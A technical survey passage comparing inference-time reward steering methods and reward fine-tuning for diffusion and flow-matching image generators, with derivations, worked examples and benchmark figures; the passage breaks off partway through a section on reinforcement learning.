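# Inference-time steering and reward fine-tuning of image generators compared

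## Image generators, reward models and the distribution both approaches aim at

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers train it on a very large collection of captioned images. The resulting base model reproduces the range of pictures in that collection, including poor ones, but users want a narrower range. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the common failures: wrong numbers and attributes of objects, duplicated or distorted limbs, styles that few people like, and harmful content.

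Two families of methods try to correct such failures using a reward, a function that assigns a number to an image, usually given its prompt. Inference-time steering leaves the network's weights unchanged and uses extra computation on each request, for example by generating several candidates and keeping the best. Reward fine-tuning changes the weights once, through further training, so that ordinary sampling afterwards produces higher-scoring images. The two families are engineered very differently, but many methods in both have the same mathematical goal, a reweighted version of the base model's distribution.

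### From noise to an image

Most current image generators are diffusion models or flow-matching models. Training for either kind mixes a clean image x₀ with Gaussian noise ε in varying proportions (in the simplest flow-matching recipe, xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε) and fits a network that predicts how to undo the mixing. Sampling then runs from t = 1, pure noise, down to t = 0. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) gives a plain account of the loop. The network receives the current noisy image, the time and the prompt, and returns a velocity v, which encodes the direction of the average of all clean images consistent with that input. The sampler takes a small step,

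xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) · v(xᵢ; tᵢ, prompt),

and queries the network again. After a few dozen such steps the noise has gone.

Because the velocity points to an average, it can be used to estimate the finished image from any intermediate step. For the recipe above, the estimate is xₜ − t·v. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) describes this projection. The estimate is blurry early in sampling, because many clean images are consistent with near-total noise, and it sharpens later. Steering methods rely heavily on this estimate because reward functions are meant to score clean images.

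*Generative Models* (2026) distinguishes flow models from diffusion models by the equation behind the sampler. A flow follows an ordinary differential equation, with no randomness after the start, while a diffusion model follows a stochastic one, with a little fresh noise at each step. The distinction is not strict in practice, because diffusion models also have a deterministic sampler, the probability-flow equation, which preserves the distribution of images at every noise level. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses this equation for its analysis. *Training-Free Reward-Guided Image Editing via Trajectory Optimal Control* (2025) writes both kinds of model as one stochastic equation, with the flow as its zero-noise case. Search methods that copy a promising half-finished image need the stochastic version, because otherwise all the copies would develop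 identically.

A seed is the number that initializes the random generator and so fixes the starting noise. *FlowOpt* (2025) describes a whole deterministic sampling run as a function f of this noise and the prompt. The same seed, prompt and settings therefore give the same picture, and a new seed gives a different picture for the same prompt. Many generators run this process on a compressed representation, the latent, so a decoder must turn the final latent into pixels before a pixel-based reward can be computed.

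Classifier-free guidance is a form of steering that most users of these models already apply, often without noticing. At each step the sampler runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and moves along v(empty) + w·[v(prompt) − v(empty)]. Setting w = 1 gives plain sampling for the prompt. A larger w exaggerates the difference the prompt makes, so the images follow the prompt more closely and vary less. Guidance uses no reward model. When researchers compare methods for raising a reward, the "base model" is often the guided sampler, so any distance from the base is measured from a distribution that guidance has already changed.

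### What counts as a reward

The most common rewards are learned preference scores, networks fitted to human choices between images. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs. They fitted a score f by minimizing −log σ(f(preferred) − f(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function. The difference between two images' scores is then the predicted log-odds that a person prefers the first to the second.

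The ImageReward score picked the preferred image in 65.1% of held-out pairs, close to the 65.3% rate at which annotators agreed with each other. CLIP, an older measure of how well an image matches a text, picked it in 54.8%, and chance would give 50%. The test prompts came from annotators who agreed with the researchers more than usual, which may slightly inflate ImageReward's accuracy. Average scores over many images are far more reliable than scores for single images. When the researchers ranked six generators on 100 prompts, the average ImageReward score put all six in the same order.

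Other preference scores differ mainly in whose preferences they learn. PickScore was trained on *Pick-a-Pic*, a dataset of choices by users of a web application. According to *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), the user writes a caption, receives two images, chooses one, and sees a new image in place of the rejected one. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that the first public version has over 500,000 examples. It also describes data for the Human Preference Score (HPS) as 98,000 Stable Diffusion images with 25,205 annotations from a Discord community. *HPSv3* (2025) increases the data to 1.17 million pairwise comparisons, includes real photographs among the images, and builds the score on a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together.

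Some rewards measure whether an image matches its prompt rather than how attractive it is. GenEval, a benchmark of prompt-following, runs an object detector over the image and tests whether the requested objects are present in the right number, colour and position. For prompts that request written words, a text-recognition program can compare the lettering in the image with the requested string. A general vision-language model can answer a question such as whether the dog is to the left of the bench, and its answer becomes the score. These checks are harder to dispute than a taste score, but each covers only what it tests, so an ugly image passes GenEval if it shows the requested objects correctly.

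The same function can serve as a picker, which selects among candidate images, or as a judge, which evaluates the result afterwards. An experiment should not use one function for both, because selection favours images that the picker overrates, and the same errors would then inflate the measured quality.

### The tilted target

If the objective contained only the reward, the best possible generator would produce whatever image the scoring function rates highest, however strange. So both families commonly add a price for leaving the base model. Let p be the base model's distribution over images for one prompt, q any candidate replacement, and R(q) the mean reward under q. The price is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

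KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log[q(x)/p(x)],

the average, over images drawn from q, of the log ratio between their new and old probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when q equals p and infinite when q produces something that p never produces. The objective is to find the q that maximizes

R(q) − β·KL(q‖p),

where β sets the price per nat.

The solution takes a few lines. Define the tilted distribution

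π(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p(x) exp(r(x)/β),

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing out the divergence of q from π gives

KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖p) − R(q)/β + log Z.

Multiply by β and rearrange:

R(q) − β·KL(q‖p) = β log Z − β·KL(q‖π).

The term β log Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative. The left side is therefore largest when KL(q‖π) is zero, that is, when q equals π. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) organize their whole tutorial on steering, *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, around this distribution. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gives it as the common target of gradient guidance and KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Papers on steering usually write λ for 1/β and call it the tilt strength, so π(x) is proportional to p(x) exp(λ r(x)).

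Adding a constant to every reward leaves the tilted distribution unchanged, because Z absorbs it. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling λ, so a λ of 3 for ImageReward is not comparable to a λ of 3 for PickScore. An image that the base model cannot produce keeps probability zero at any λ, because the tilt only reweights the base model's distribution. If r is the log-probability that a classifier assigns to some label, then at λ = 1 the tilted distribution is the base model conditioned on that label, by Bayes' rule, as Uehara and colleagues point out.

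The same distribution can also be derived without a penalty term. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) sets a target mean reward and looks for the distribution closest to the base in KL divergence that reaches it. The solution is again a tilt, with the smallest λ that meets the target. Difficult prompts need a larger λ than prompts on which the base model already does well, so the paper's method sets λ separately for each prompt.

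### Three kinds of image

To see how fast the tilt works, suppose the base model produces three kinds of image for some prompt: common ones with reward 0, better ones with reward 1, and rare, excellent ones with reward 2.

| | Common (reward 0) | Better (reward 1) | Excellent (reward 2) | Mean reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 |
| λ = 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
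| λ = 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 1.46 | 2.5 |
| λ → ∞ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4.6 |

At λ = 1 the weights are 0.90, 0.09·e ≈ 0.245 and 0.01·e² ≈ 0.074. They sum to Z ≈ 1.22, and dividing by Z gives the probabilities in the table. Each extra point of reward multiplies an image's relative probability by e, about 2.7, so the common kind is still the majority. At λ = 3 the factor per point is about 20, so the probability of the excellent kind relative to the common kind rises by a factor of about 403, and the excellent kind makes up 60% of the output.

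The KL column gives each distribution's divergence from the base. Moving from the base to λ = 1 raises mean reward by 0.21 and adds 0.12 nats of divergence. Moving on to λ = 3 raises mean reward by another 1.14 but adds about 2.4 nats, so the gain per nat is smaller. Still, at either λ, no other distribution reaches the same mean reward with less divergence. For example, a generator that matched the λ = 3 mean of 1.46 by producing only the common and the excellent kind would have a divergence of 2.8 nats.

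### Why nobody can sample it directly

With three kinds of image, Z is a sum of three terms. For a real generator, each prompt has its own Z, which is a sum over every possible image. The obvious estimate, the average of exp(λr) over images drawn from the base model, fails when the tilt is strong. In the example at λ = 3, the excellent kind contributes 60% of Z but appears on average once in a hundred draws. Fifty draws include no excellent images with probability 0.61, and the estimate then averages about 2.7, compared with the true value of 6.7.

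The step-by-step structure of the sampler offers a way around Z. Mix the tilted distribution with noise, just as training mixes clean images with noise. The density of a noisy image xₜ is then the base model's density at xₜ, multiplied by the average of exp(λ r(x₀)) over the clean images x₀ that could still develop from xₜ, and divided by Z. Take logarithms and then the gradient with respect to xₜ. Since Z is a constant it drops out, leaving

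∇ log πₜ(xₜ) = ∇ log pₜ(xₜ) + ∇ log E[exp(λ r(x₀)) | xₜ].

The base network already supplies the score, ∇ log pₜ, so the optimal correction to each denoising step is the gradient of the log of the expected exponentiated reward. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) also uses this form. For samplers with discrete random steps, Uehara and colleagues give the matching rule, which is to reweight the possible next states by exp(λV). Here V = (1/λ) log E[exp(λr)] is the soft value of a state, with the expectation taken over the final reward r when sampling continues from that state. Following this rule at every step produces exactly the tilted distribution.

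The three-kind example can illustrate the look-ahead. Suppose that halfway through sampling every image is in one of two noisy states. State A, with probability 0.9, leads to the common kind 95% of the time and to the better kind 5% of the time. State B, with probability 0.1, leads to the common, better and excellent kinds with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. At λ = 3 the expected exponentiated reward is about 1.95 from A and 49.8 from B. The corrected sampler reweights the states by these values, so it should pass through B about 74% of the time, up from 10%, even though no image is excellent yet at that stage. B's soft value is 1.30, twice its average reward of 0.65, because the exponential gives so much weight to the rare best outcome.

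The starting noise needs the same treatment. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) defines the KL penalty over the entire denoising path, including the initial noise, and the optimal output distribution is again the tilted one. With a deterministic sampler, all the randomness is in the initial noise, so the whole tilt has to be applied there.

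The intractable sum is now an expectation over the possible futures of each noisy image, but that expectation can't be computed either. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) attributes the difficulty to unfinished trajectories, most of which carry little information about the final reward. Xu and colleagues observed this when they scored the predicted clean image along a 40-step run. Every image scored low up to step 15. Good images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and the score separated them reliably only after step 30.

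Practical methods approximate the expectation. Many score the predicted clean image, which takes little compute. However, that prediction is an average of the possible final images, and its reward generally differs from their average reward. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* describes the resulting bias as substantial at high noise. Other methods finish the image several times from the same state and average the scores, which requires extra runs. Others train a network to predict the final reward from the noisy image. The same paper does this, but it fits the plain average reward because training on the soft value was less stable. The plain and soft values are close when the rewards are small in scale, but they differ by a factor of two in the example above at λ = 3.

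### What complexity theory says about the target

In *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, a paper for the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi study whether a cleverer algorithm could do without these substitutes when the reward is very simple. They assume that the base model's images have bounded size and that the algorithm can access the model's exact score at every point and noise level. The reward is a quadratic function of the image, r(x) = xᵀAx + bᵀx, where x is the vector of pixel values and λ is absorbed into the scale of r.

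Linear rewards, with A = 0, are easy to handle. After tilting by exp(v·x), the score at x and noise level σ equals the base score at the shifted point x + σ²v/√(1 − σ²), plus the constant v/√(1 − σ²). An ordinary sampler can use this corrected score and still make only one query per step. Moitra and colleagues remark that earlier researchers seem to have overlooked this simple fact.

The result no longer holds if the reward curves the wrong way in even one direction. An example is the reward r(x) = −c(w·x)², which penalizes an image more the further a single linear measurement of it, w·x, is from zero. (In matrix terms, A is negative and of rank one.) In the proof, the base distribution is uniform over all vectors of +1s and −1s, and w is a list of whole numbers. The high-reward vectors are then the ones that split the list into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether such a split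 exists is the NP-hard problem PARTITION. If one exists, at least 200/201 of the tilted probability is on such splits, so a sampler that came reasonably close to the tilted distribution would output one more than 90% of the time. An efficient sampler for all such cases would let randomized algorithms solve every problem in NP quickly, which few complexity theorists believe possible.

The argument needs whole numbers that may be exponentially large, so it does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the entries in A. The authors acknowledge this gap and think such an algorithm is unlikely, but they leave the question open.

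Sampling is easier when the reward curves the other way, as with ½‖Lx‖², which pushes a few linear measurements away from zero. The Hubbard–Stratonovich transform rewrites exp(½‖Lx‖²) as an average of exp(z·Lx) over Gaussian vectors z, so the curved tilt is a mixture of linear tilts. The algorithm estimates the weight of each z on a grid, draws one z according to those weights, and runs the linear sampler. The grid grows exponentially with the number of measurements. If that number is unlimited, the problem is hard again, by reduction from MAX-CUT, even if the running time may grow with the matrix entries. A follow-up paper, *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026), extends the efficient case from quadratics to any sufficiently smooth convex function of a few linear measurements.

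The theorem does not prove that tilting a real image model towards a real preference score is infeasible, because its hard instances are worst cases on a hypercube and PickScore is not quadratic. But quadratic penalties like those in the hard instances do arise in ordinary image tasks. Filling in a missing region of a photograph, for example, amounts to a tilt by −‖Mx − y‖²/2σ², where M selects the known pixels y. The theorem also applies to training, since it covers every randomized procedure that runs in polynomial time, including one that first fits new weights and then samples from them.

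The results assume exact scores, but a trained network's scores have errors. These errors are small on average over images the base model tends to produce, but a tilted sampler moves toward images the base model rarely produces, where the errors may be larger. Moitra and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### Methods that aim elsewhere

Reward-gradient guidance, particle methods, KL-penalized reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization (DPO) all aim at the tilted distribution and approximate it with varying success. DPO's loss is derived from the same penalized objective that reinforcement learning uses. Uehara and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning targets this distribution only implicitly, because optimization and approximation errors separate the trained model from it.

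Some fine-tuning methods drop the KL penalty. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, include in this group the direct tuning method that came with ImageReward and an early reinforcement-learning method by Black and colleagues, both well known. The ImageReward method restrains the model by continuing to train on captioned images alongside the reward, but this does not define a tilt. Pure reward maximization, run to the end, leaves only the top-scoring images, as in the bottom row of the table above. In practice people stop training earlier, so how far the model has moved depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and no stated λ describes the result.

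Keeping the highest-reward image from several draws also produces a different distribution from the tilted one. In the three-kind example, keeping the best of ten images gives the common kind 35% of the time, the better kind 56% and the excellent kind 10%. No single λ produces those proportions, because the better kind's gain over the common kind corresponds to a λ of about 2.8, while the excellent kind's corresponds to about 1.6. As the number of draws grows, the share of excellent images approaches 100%. If one instead picks among the draws at random with weights exp(λr), the result approaches the tilted distribution as the number of draws increases. This is the importance sampling that Singhal and colleagues take as their starting point. Classifier-free guidance does not necessarily sample from the prompt-tilted distribution it appears to target either; Moitra and colleagues cite an analysis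 of simple mixtures that shows the discrepancy.

Replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance changes the target distribution. Moitra and colleagues compare it with Wasserstein distance, which penalizes how far each sample has to move. Their base distribution has two equal peaks, at −2 and +2, and the reward favours values near +2. The KL tilt mostly changes how often each peak occurs, leaving about 11% of samples in the left one. The Wasserstein solution keeps half the samples in each group but shifts the left peak to 0. For images, the Wasserstein solution would edit each picture towards a higher score, whereas the KL tilt would produce high-scoring pictures more often. Using Wasserstein distance also turns the negative rank-one quadratic, for which KL sampling is intractable, into an ordinary convex optimization problem.

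## Steering while sampling: guidance, particles and noise search

Steering methods differ in when they use the reward. Best-of-n uses it once, on finished images. Reward-gradient guidance and particle methods use it during sampling, when only a noisy image exists. Noise search runs the whole sampler repeatedly and uses the reward scores to choose better noise. Below, T is the number of denoising steps and a model call is one pass through the generator. Classifier-free guidance needs two passes per step, which doubles the number of model calls for every method.

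### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n starting noises for the prompt, runs the sampler on each, scores only the finished images and returns the highest-scoring one. This takes nT model calls, n reward calls and no gradients. The runs don't interact, so with n processors the user waits about as long as for one image.

Best-of-N sampling uses most of its computation on images it discards, and the benefit of drawing more images falls quickly. If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 images is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77, and the best of 1,000 is only 3.24. The gains from adding denoising steps flatten sooner, typically after a few dozen steps, according to Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*.

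### Following the gradient of the reward

The exact correction, the gradient of log E[exp(λr)], averages over all the clean images that could still develop. Reward-gradient guidance replaces all those images with one, the predicted clean image x̂₀, so the expression shrinks to λ r(x̂₀). Each step then has four parts:

1. Call the generator to get the velocity v, and compute x̂₀ = xₜ − t·v.
2. Decode x̂₀ into pixels and compute its reward.
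3. Differentiate the reward with respect to the noisy image, g = ∇ r(x̂₀).
4. Move to xₜ + (t′ − t)·v + λₜ·g, where t′ is the next time.

Jeon and Kim (2026), in *RadAG*, trace this form to diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which reconstructs images from incomplete measurements and uses their log-likelihood as the reward. The strength λₜ rarely corresponds to a known tilt strength, because it includes scaling factors that depend on the noise schedule and because practitioners tune it.

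Computing g takes the most compute. Since x̂₀ depends on the generator's output, every step requires backpropagating through the reward model, the decoder and every layer of the generator. A plain sampler decodes once, at the end, whereas a guided 100-step sampler decodes 100 times and also runs 100 backward passes. The steps have to run in order, so a second processor does little to shorten the wait for a single image.

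### Particle methods and FK steering

Particle methods need no derivative of the reward. They run k trajectories side by side and at certain steps replace the unpromising ones with copies of the promising ones. Singhal and colleagues put several such methods into one framework, Feynman–Kac (FK) steering, which takes its name from a branch of probability theory used to simulate rare events. The algorithm is short:

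1. Draw k starting noises. Each one begins a trajectory, called a particle.
2. Advance every particle by one step of a stochastic sampler.
3. At the steps on a resampling schedule, score each particle's predicted clean image and convert the score into a positive weight, the potential G.
4. Draw k particles from the current k, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to G.
5. Continue until the images are finished, then return all k or only the best.

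Along any path from noise to image, the product of the potentials must equal exp(λ r(x₀)), where r(x₀) is the reward of the finished image. The particles then follow the tilted distribution more closely as k grows, whatever scores the method uses at intermediate steps. Steps off the schedule have G = 1.

Many choices of potential meet the condition. Setting G = 1 at every step except the last, where G = exp(λr), gives ordinary importance sampling. The difference potential is exp(λ × (score now − previous score)). The intermediate scores cancel in the product, leaving only the final reward, provided the starting noise is assigned a score of zero. The max potential is exp(λ × highest score so far), and the last potential divides out the excess.

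The choice of potential matters when k is small. ImageReward scores have a ceiling near 2, and a particle that reaches it early gets no further boost from the difference potential, so resampling may drop it. With four particles on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the average particle's GenEval score was 0.616 with the max potential and 0.578 with the difference potential. The max potential also left the particles more alike.

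To see how hard resampling selects, suppose four particles have scores of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3 at the first checkpoint. At λ = 10, the value that Singhal and colleagues use with ImageReward, the best particle wins each draw with probability 0.94, and it takes all four places 77% of the time. At λ = 2 those figures are 0.45 and 4%. A common safeguard computes the effective sample size, 1/Σw², where the w are the potentials scaled to add up to one. It is 1.1 in the first case and 3.1 in the second. Standard practice resamples only when this number falls below k/2, so that particles of similar promise survive. (The appendix of the FK paper prints the rule the other way round, which looks like a slip.)

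SVDD (soft value-based decoding in diffusion models) selects more aggressively. At each step, it draws k possible next states from the current noisy image, chooses one according to the rewards of their predicted clean images, and continues from that one alone. As λ grows, this becomes best-of-k at every step. All later candidates descend from each choice, so an early mistake affects the rest of the run. SVDD also scores k candidates at each step, while FK steering scores its particles only at a few checkpoints.

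### What FK steering costs in seconds

Singhal and colleagues timed the combinations on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 100 steps and ImageReward as the reward. FK steering resampled at five points, including the end, and the scores in the table are for its best particle.

| Method | Time | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2.4 s | 0.187 | 0.44 |
| Best of four | 7.3 s | 0.737 | 0.52 |
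| Gradient guidance, one particle | 20 s | 0.668 | 0.45 |
| FK steering, four particles | 8.1 s | 0.898 | 0.54 |
| FK steering, four particles with gradient guidance | 55 s | 1.290 | 0.56 |

Generating four plain samples took 7.3 seconds on an A100 GPU, and scoring and resampling added only 0.8 seconds. Gradient guidance with one particle took more than twice as long as FK steering with four.

This experiment used ImageReward both to select images and to score them, so GenEval is the more informative column. Gradient guidance more than tripled the ImageReward score but barely changed GenEval. Best-of-four accounts for most of FK steering's gain, and resampling adds about 0.02. The other models show the same pattern. On the larger SDXL, for example, best-of-four scored 0.635 and FK steering 0.649. Having four candidates therefore matters more than resampling them midway, at least with so few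 particles.

In the last row, gradient guidance moves the particles and resampling selects among them. Each particle's weight is also multiplied by the probability of its step under the base sampler divided by the probability of that step under the guided sampler. This ratio corrects for errors in the guidance, which guidance alone cannot do.

Particles can run on separate processors but must synchronize at every checkpoint. Spreading four particles over two GPUs cut the time from 8.1 to 5.0 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 43.5 to 21.7 seconds on SDXL.

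### Why early scores mislead

Gradient guidance, FK steering as tested above and SVDD without a trained value function all score the predicted clean image. Early in sampling, that image is an average over very different outcomes, so it can score badly even when each outcome would score well. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to turn into a dog to the left of a bench or a dog to the right of it, and either picture would score 1. The prediction shows two half-transparent dogs, which might score −0.5. A second noisy image is already certain to become a dull picture that scores 0, and its prediction also scores 0. At λ = 10, a method that uses the prediction scores favours the second noisy image by a factor of about 150, whereas the exact soft values favour the first by a factor of about 22,000.

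With enough particles, FK steering recovers from such errors because the later potentials undo the earlier ones. With four it often can't, since a particle dropped at step 20 does not come back. Among the resampling schedules that Singhal and colleagues compared, one spread its checkpoints evenly over the run, and another put all of them except the last into roughly the first third. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 at λ = 10, the best particle averaged an ImageReward score of 0.927 with the even schedule and 0.783 with the early one. The best of four independent images averaged 0.800, so early resampling did slightly worse than no resampling. The order was the same on SDXL, with averages of 1.298 for the even schedule, 1.186 for the early one and 1.236 for the best of four independent images. These results are consistent with those of Xu and colleagues, whose scores along a sampling run became reliable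 only late.

A reward model trained on noisy images can score them directly instead of relying on the blurry prediction, but each new reward requires its own training run. In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues used four particles and gradient guidance to steer a generator without class labels towards single ImageNet classes. When an ordinary classifier scored the predicted image, the finished images had an average target-class probability of 0.59 with the difference potential and 0.65 with the max potential. With a classifier trained on noisy images, the average was 0.88 for both potentials.

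Gradient guidance has no resampling to correct its error, so the error remains however carefully one runs the sampler. Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment*, measured this on handwritten digits, using a reward whose tilted distribution contains the digits in known proportions. DPS produced far too many of the most common digit.

### Searching over the noise

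A deterministic sampler always turns the same noise into the same image, so one can search for noise that produces a better image. This search scores finished images instead of blurry predictions, but each score requires a full sampling run.

Ma and colleagues compare three searches that need no gradients. Random search is best-of-n under another name. Zero-order search is local:

1. Draw a starting noise and call it the pivot.
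2. Draw N noises at a fixed distance from the pivot.
3. Run the sampler on each and score the images.
4. Make the best one the new pivot and return to step 2.

The neighbours within a round can run in parallel, but the rounds must run in sequence. A larger distance covers the noise space faster, and a larger N gives a better neighbour in each round. Search over paths instead denoises several candidates to an intermediate noise level, adds fresh noise to make several versions of each, denoises these for some steps and keeps the best branches.

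Ma and colleagues tested a generator trained on ImageNet, using 250 model calls for each image and many more for the search. Random search substantially improved the standard quality measures when the same measure was used to pick the images and to evaluate them, a setting they present only as a proof of concept. When a separate image classifier picked the images, the Inception Score, one measure of quality, kept rising, but the images lost variety and eventually collapsed onto a few types. A classifier scores each image separately and doesn't measure variety. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking and attribute it partly to random search, which ranges over the whole noise space and quickly finds images the classifier overrates. They propose local search as a milder alternative because it changes the noise only slightly each time.

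If the reward is differentiable, one can climb its gradient instead. Write f(z) for the image that the sampler makes from noise z. Each round updates

z ← z + η·∇[r(f(z)) − penalty(z)],

where η is a step size. The gradient has to pass back through all T model calls, which takes a great deal of time and memory. Ma and colleagues found no significant advantage over zero-order search on ImageNet, despite the higher cost. ReNO, short for reward-based noise optimization, makes the approach affordable by using generators that need a single step, so a round costs one forward and one backward pass. Direct noise optimization keeps the multi-step sampler. With a stochastic sampler it also treats the noise added at each step as something to optimize, which gives it many more numbers to adjust.

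The penalty keeps the noise plausible. Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from 16,384 random numbers, and a Gaussian draw of that size almost always has a length within a few units of 128. Without a penalty, gradient ascent can produce noise unlike any used to train the generator, and the resulting image may score well but look broken. ReNO penalizes unusual lengths, and direct noise optimization penalizes noise whose statistics no longer look Gaussian. Both methods search for nearby noise with a high score rather than sampling from the tilted distribution, and how far they go depends on the penalty, the step size and the number of rounds.

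The next table counts the work for one returned image with a 100-step sampler. The settings for the noise searches are illustrative.

| Method | Model calls | Reward calls | Backward passes through the generator | What can run in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 400 | 4 | 0 | All four runs |
| Reward-gradient guidance | 100 | 100 | 100 | Nothing |
| FK steering, 4 particles, 5 checkpoints | 400 | 20 | 0 | Particles, between checkpoints |
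| The same with gradient guidance | 400 | about 400 | 400 | Particles, between checkpoints |
| SVDD, 4 candidates per step | about 400 | about 400 | 0 | Candidates within a step |
| Zero-order search, 4 neighbours, 10 rounds | 4,000 | 40 | 0 | Neighbours within a round |
| Gradient search through the full sampler, 50 rounds | 5,000 | 50 | 5,000 | Nothing |
| ReNO with a one-step generator, 50 rounds | 50 | 50 | 50 | Nothing |

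### Cheaper gradients: RadAG

RadAG, short for reward-adversarial attention guidance, shortens the backward pass. In each block of a transformer-based generator, attention scores determine how much every part of the image draws on every other part. RadAG backpropagates the reward only as far as the attention scores of one late block. It shifts those scores in the direction that lowers the reward, then reruns the last few blocks to get a deliberately worse velocity, v_worse. The sampler moves along v + w·(v − v_worse), the same extrapolation as in classifier-free guidance, with the worse prediction replacing the one for the empty prompt. Jeon and Kim prove that for small shifts this raises the reward of the predicted clean image. RadAG reduces the computation that guidance needs, but it still relies on that prediction and so does not remove the bias.

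They tested RadAG on FLUX.2-klein, a recent four-step generator, in versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They report that RadAG takes 30 to 65% less time than earlier methods that use reward gradients or select among candidates. On the smaller model, an image took 0.611 seconds without guidance and 1.864 seconds with RadAG. The average PickScore rose from 22.89 to 25.29, compared with 23.03 for DPS, 23.39 for SVDD and 24.95 for NoiseTilt, the strongest earlier method in that test. Scores on ImageReward and HPSv2, which were not used for guidance, also rose.

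The earlier methods ran with their original settings, which for DPS were barely strong enough to change the reward, so tuning might close some of the gap. The main comparison also omits best-of-3, which would take about as long as RadAG. On another generator, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the older gradient method FreeDoM reached a higher PickScore than RadAG but took 2.3 times as long.

### Sharper look-aheads: Meta Flow Maps

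Potaptchik and colleagues attack the bias instead. A Meta Flow Map is a network that takes a noisy image together with some fresh noise and returns, in one call, a possible finished image. Different fresh noise gives a different image, and over many draws the results follow the distribution of clean images that could develop from that state. In the example above, it would return a dog on the left about half the time and a dog on the right otherwise, and never two half-transparent ones. The sampler draws N such images at each step, computes

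∇ log[(1/N) Σ exp(r(x̂ᵢ))], with λ absorbed into r,

and adds the result to the step. As N grows, this converges to the exact correction. Even at N = 1 the method differs from DPS, because it takes the gradient of the reward at a plausible image and not at an average.

One experiment compared the method with best-of-n on ImageNet images of tabby cats, using ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 in turn as the reward and averaging over 128 images per setting. For all three rewards, steering with N = 1 scored higher than best-of-1,000 and used less than a hundredth of the model calls. Images steered by HPSv2 also beat best-of-1,000 on PickScore, and images steered by PickScore beat it on HPSv2, which is evidence against the method simply exploiting one reward's errors.

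That result covers one class and one kind of picture. Best-of-1,000 is also a weak baseline for the computation it uses, because the best of n improves so slowly as n grows. The method needs a Meta Flow Map, which the developers had to train from an existing fast generator. The map only has to be trained once and works for every later reward, but a user of an ordinary released model doesn't have one. Image quality also drops slightly. In four steps, the map reaches a Fréchet inception distance (a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, where lower is better) of 1.97, against 1.51 for the generator it came from.

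### Sharing the best candidate: Best-of-N Guidance

*Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* improves the whole set of candidates without gradients or extra model calls. At several intermediate steps, it rates the predicted clean images of all N particles and finds the best one, x̂_best. For every other particle i, it adds (x̂_best − x̂ᵢ)/σₜ² to the generator's score, where σₜ is the noise level. This shifts the particle's predicted image onto the best one. The particles keep their own noise, so they can still finish as different pictures.

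The paper derives the rule as a limit of tilted sampling. For a finite λ, the right target for a particle is a weighted average of the candidate images, where each candidate's weight depends on its reward and on how likely the particle is to develop into it. As λ goes to infinity, the reward outweighs this likelihood, so the rule can pull a particle towards an image it would hardly ever have produced.

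The method came first in 29 of 36 comparisons with plain best-of-n and FK-type resampling methods. The paper reports 1.3 times the ImageReward score and 1.6 times the speed of a recent method that samples finished images in advance. The score ratio is hard to interpret because ImageReward has no natural zero, so adding a constant to every score would change the ratio. The rule chooses x̂_best from one-step predictions, so at an early step it can steer the entire set towards an image that looked best only while it was blurred.

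## Training the reward into the weights: RL, DPO and direct reward fine-tuning

Reward fine-tuning does its extra work once, during training, while steering repeats it for every image. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates images, a reward function scores them, and training makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of images that people have already compared, without a reward model. Direct reward fine-tuning backpropagates the reward's gradient through the sampler to update the weights.

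### Denoising as a series of decisions

RL needs the probability that the model assigns to its own output. For a finished image this is intractable, because many noise paths lead to the same image. In 2023 Black and colleagues avoided this problem with denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats each denoising step as a decision. The state is the prompt, the time and the current noisy image. The action is the next noisy image, and the reward comes only at the end.

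A stochastic sampler draws each next image from a Gaussian whose mean the network computes, so the probability of a single step is easy to write down. The policy gradient needs only these:

∇E[r] = E[ r(x₀) · Σ ∇ log pθ(xₜ′ | xₜ) ],

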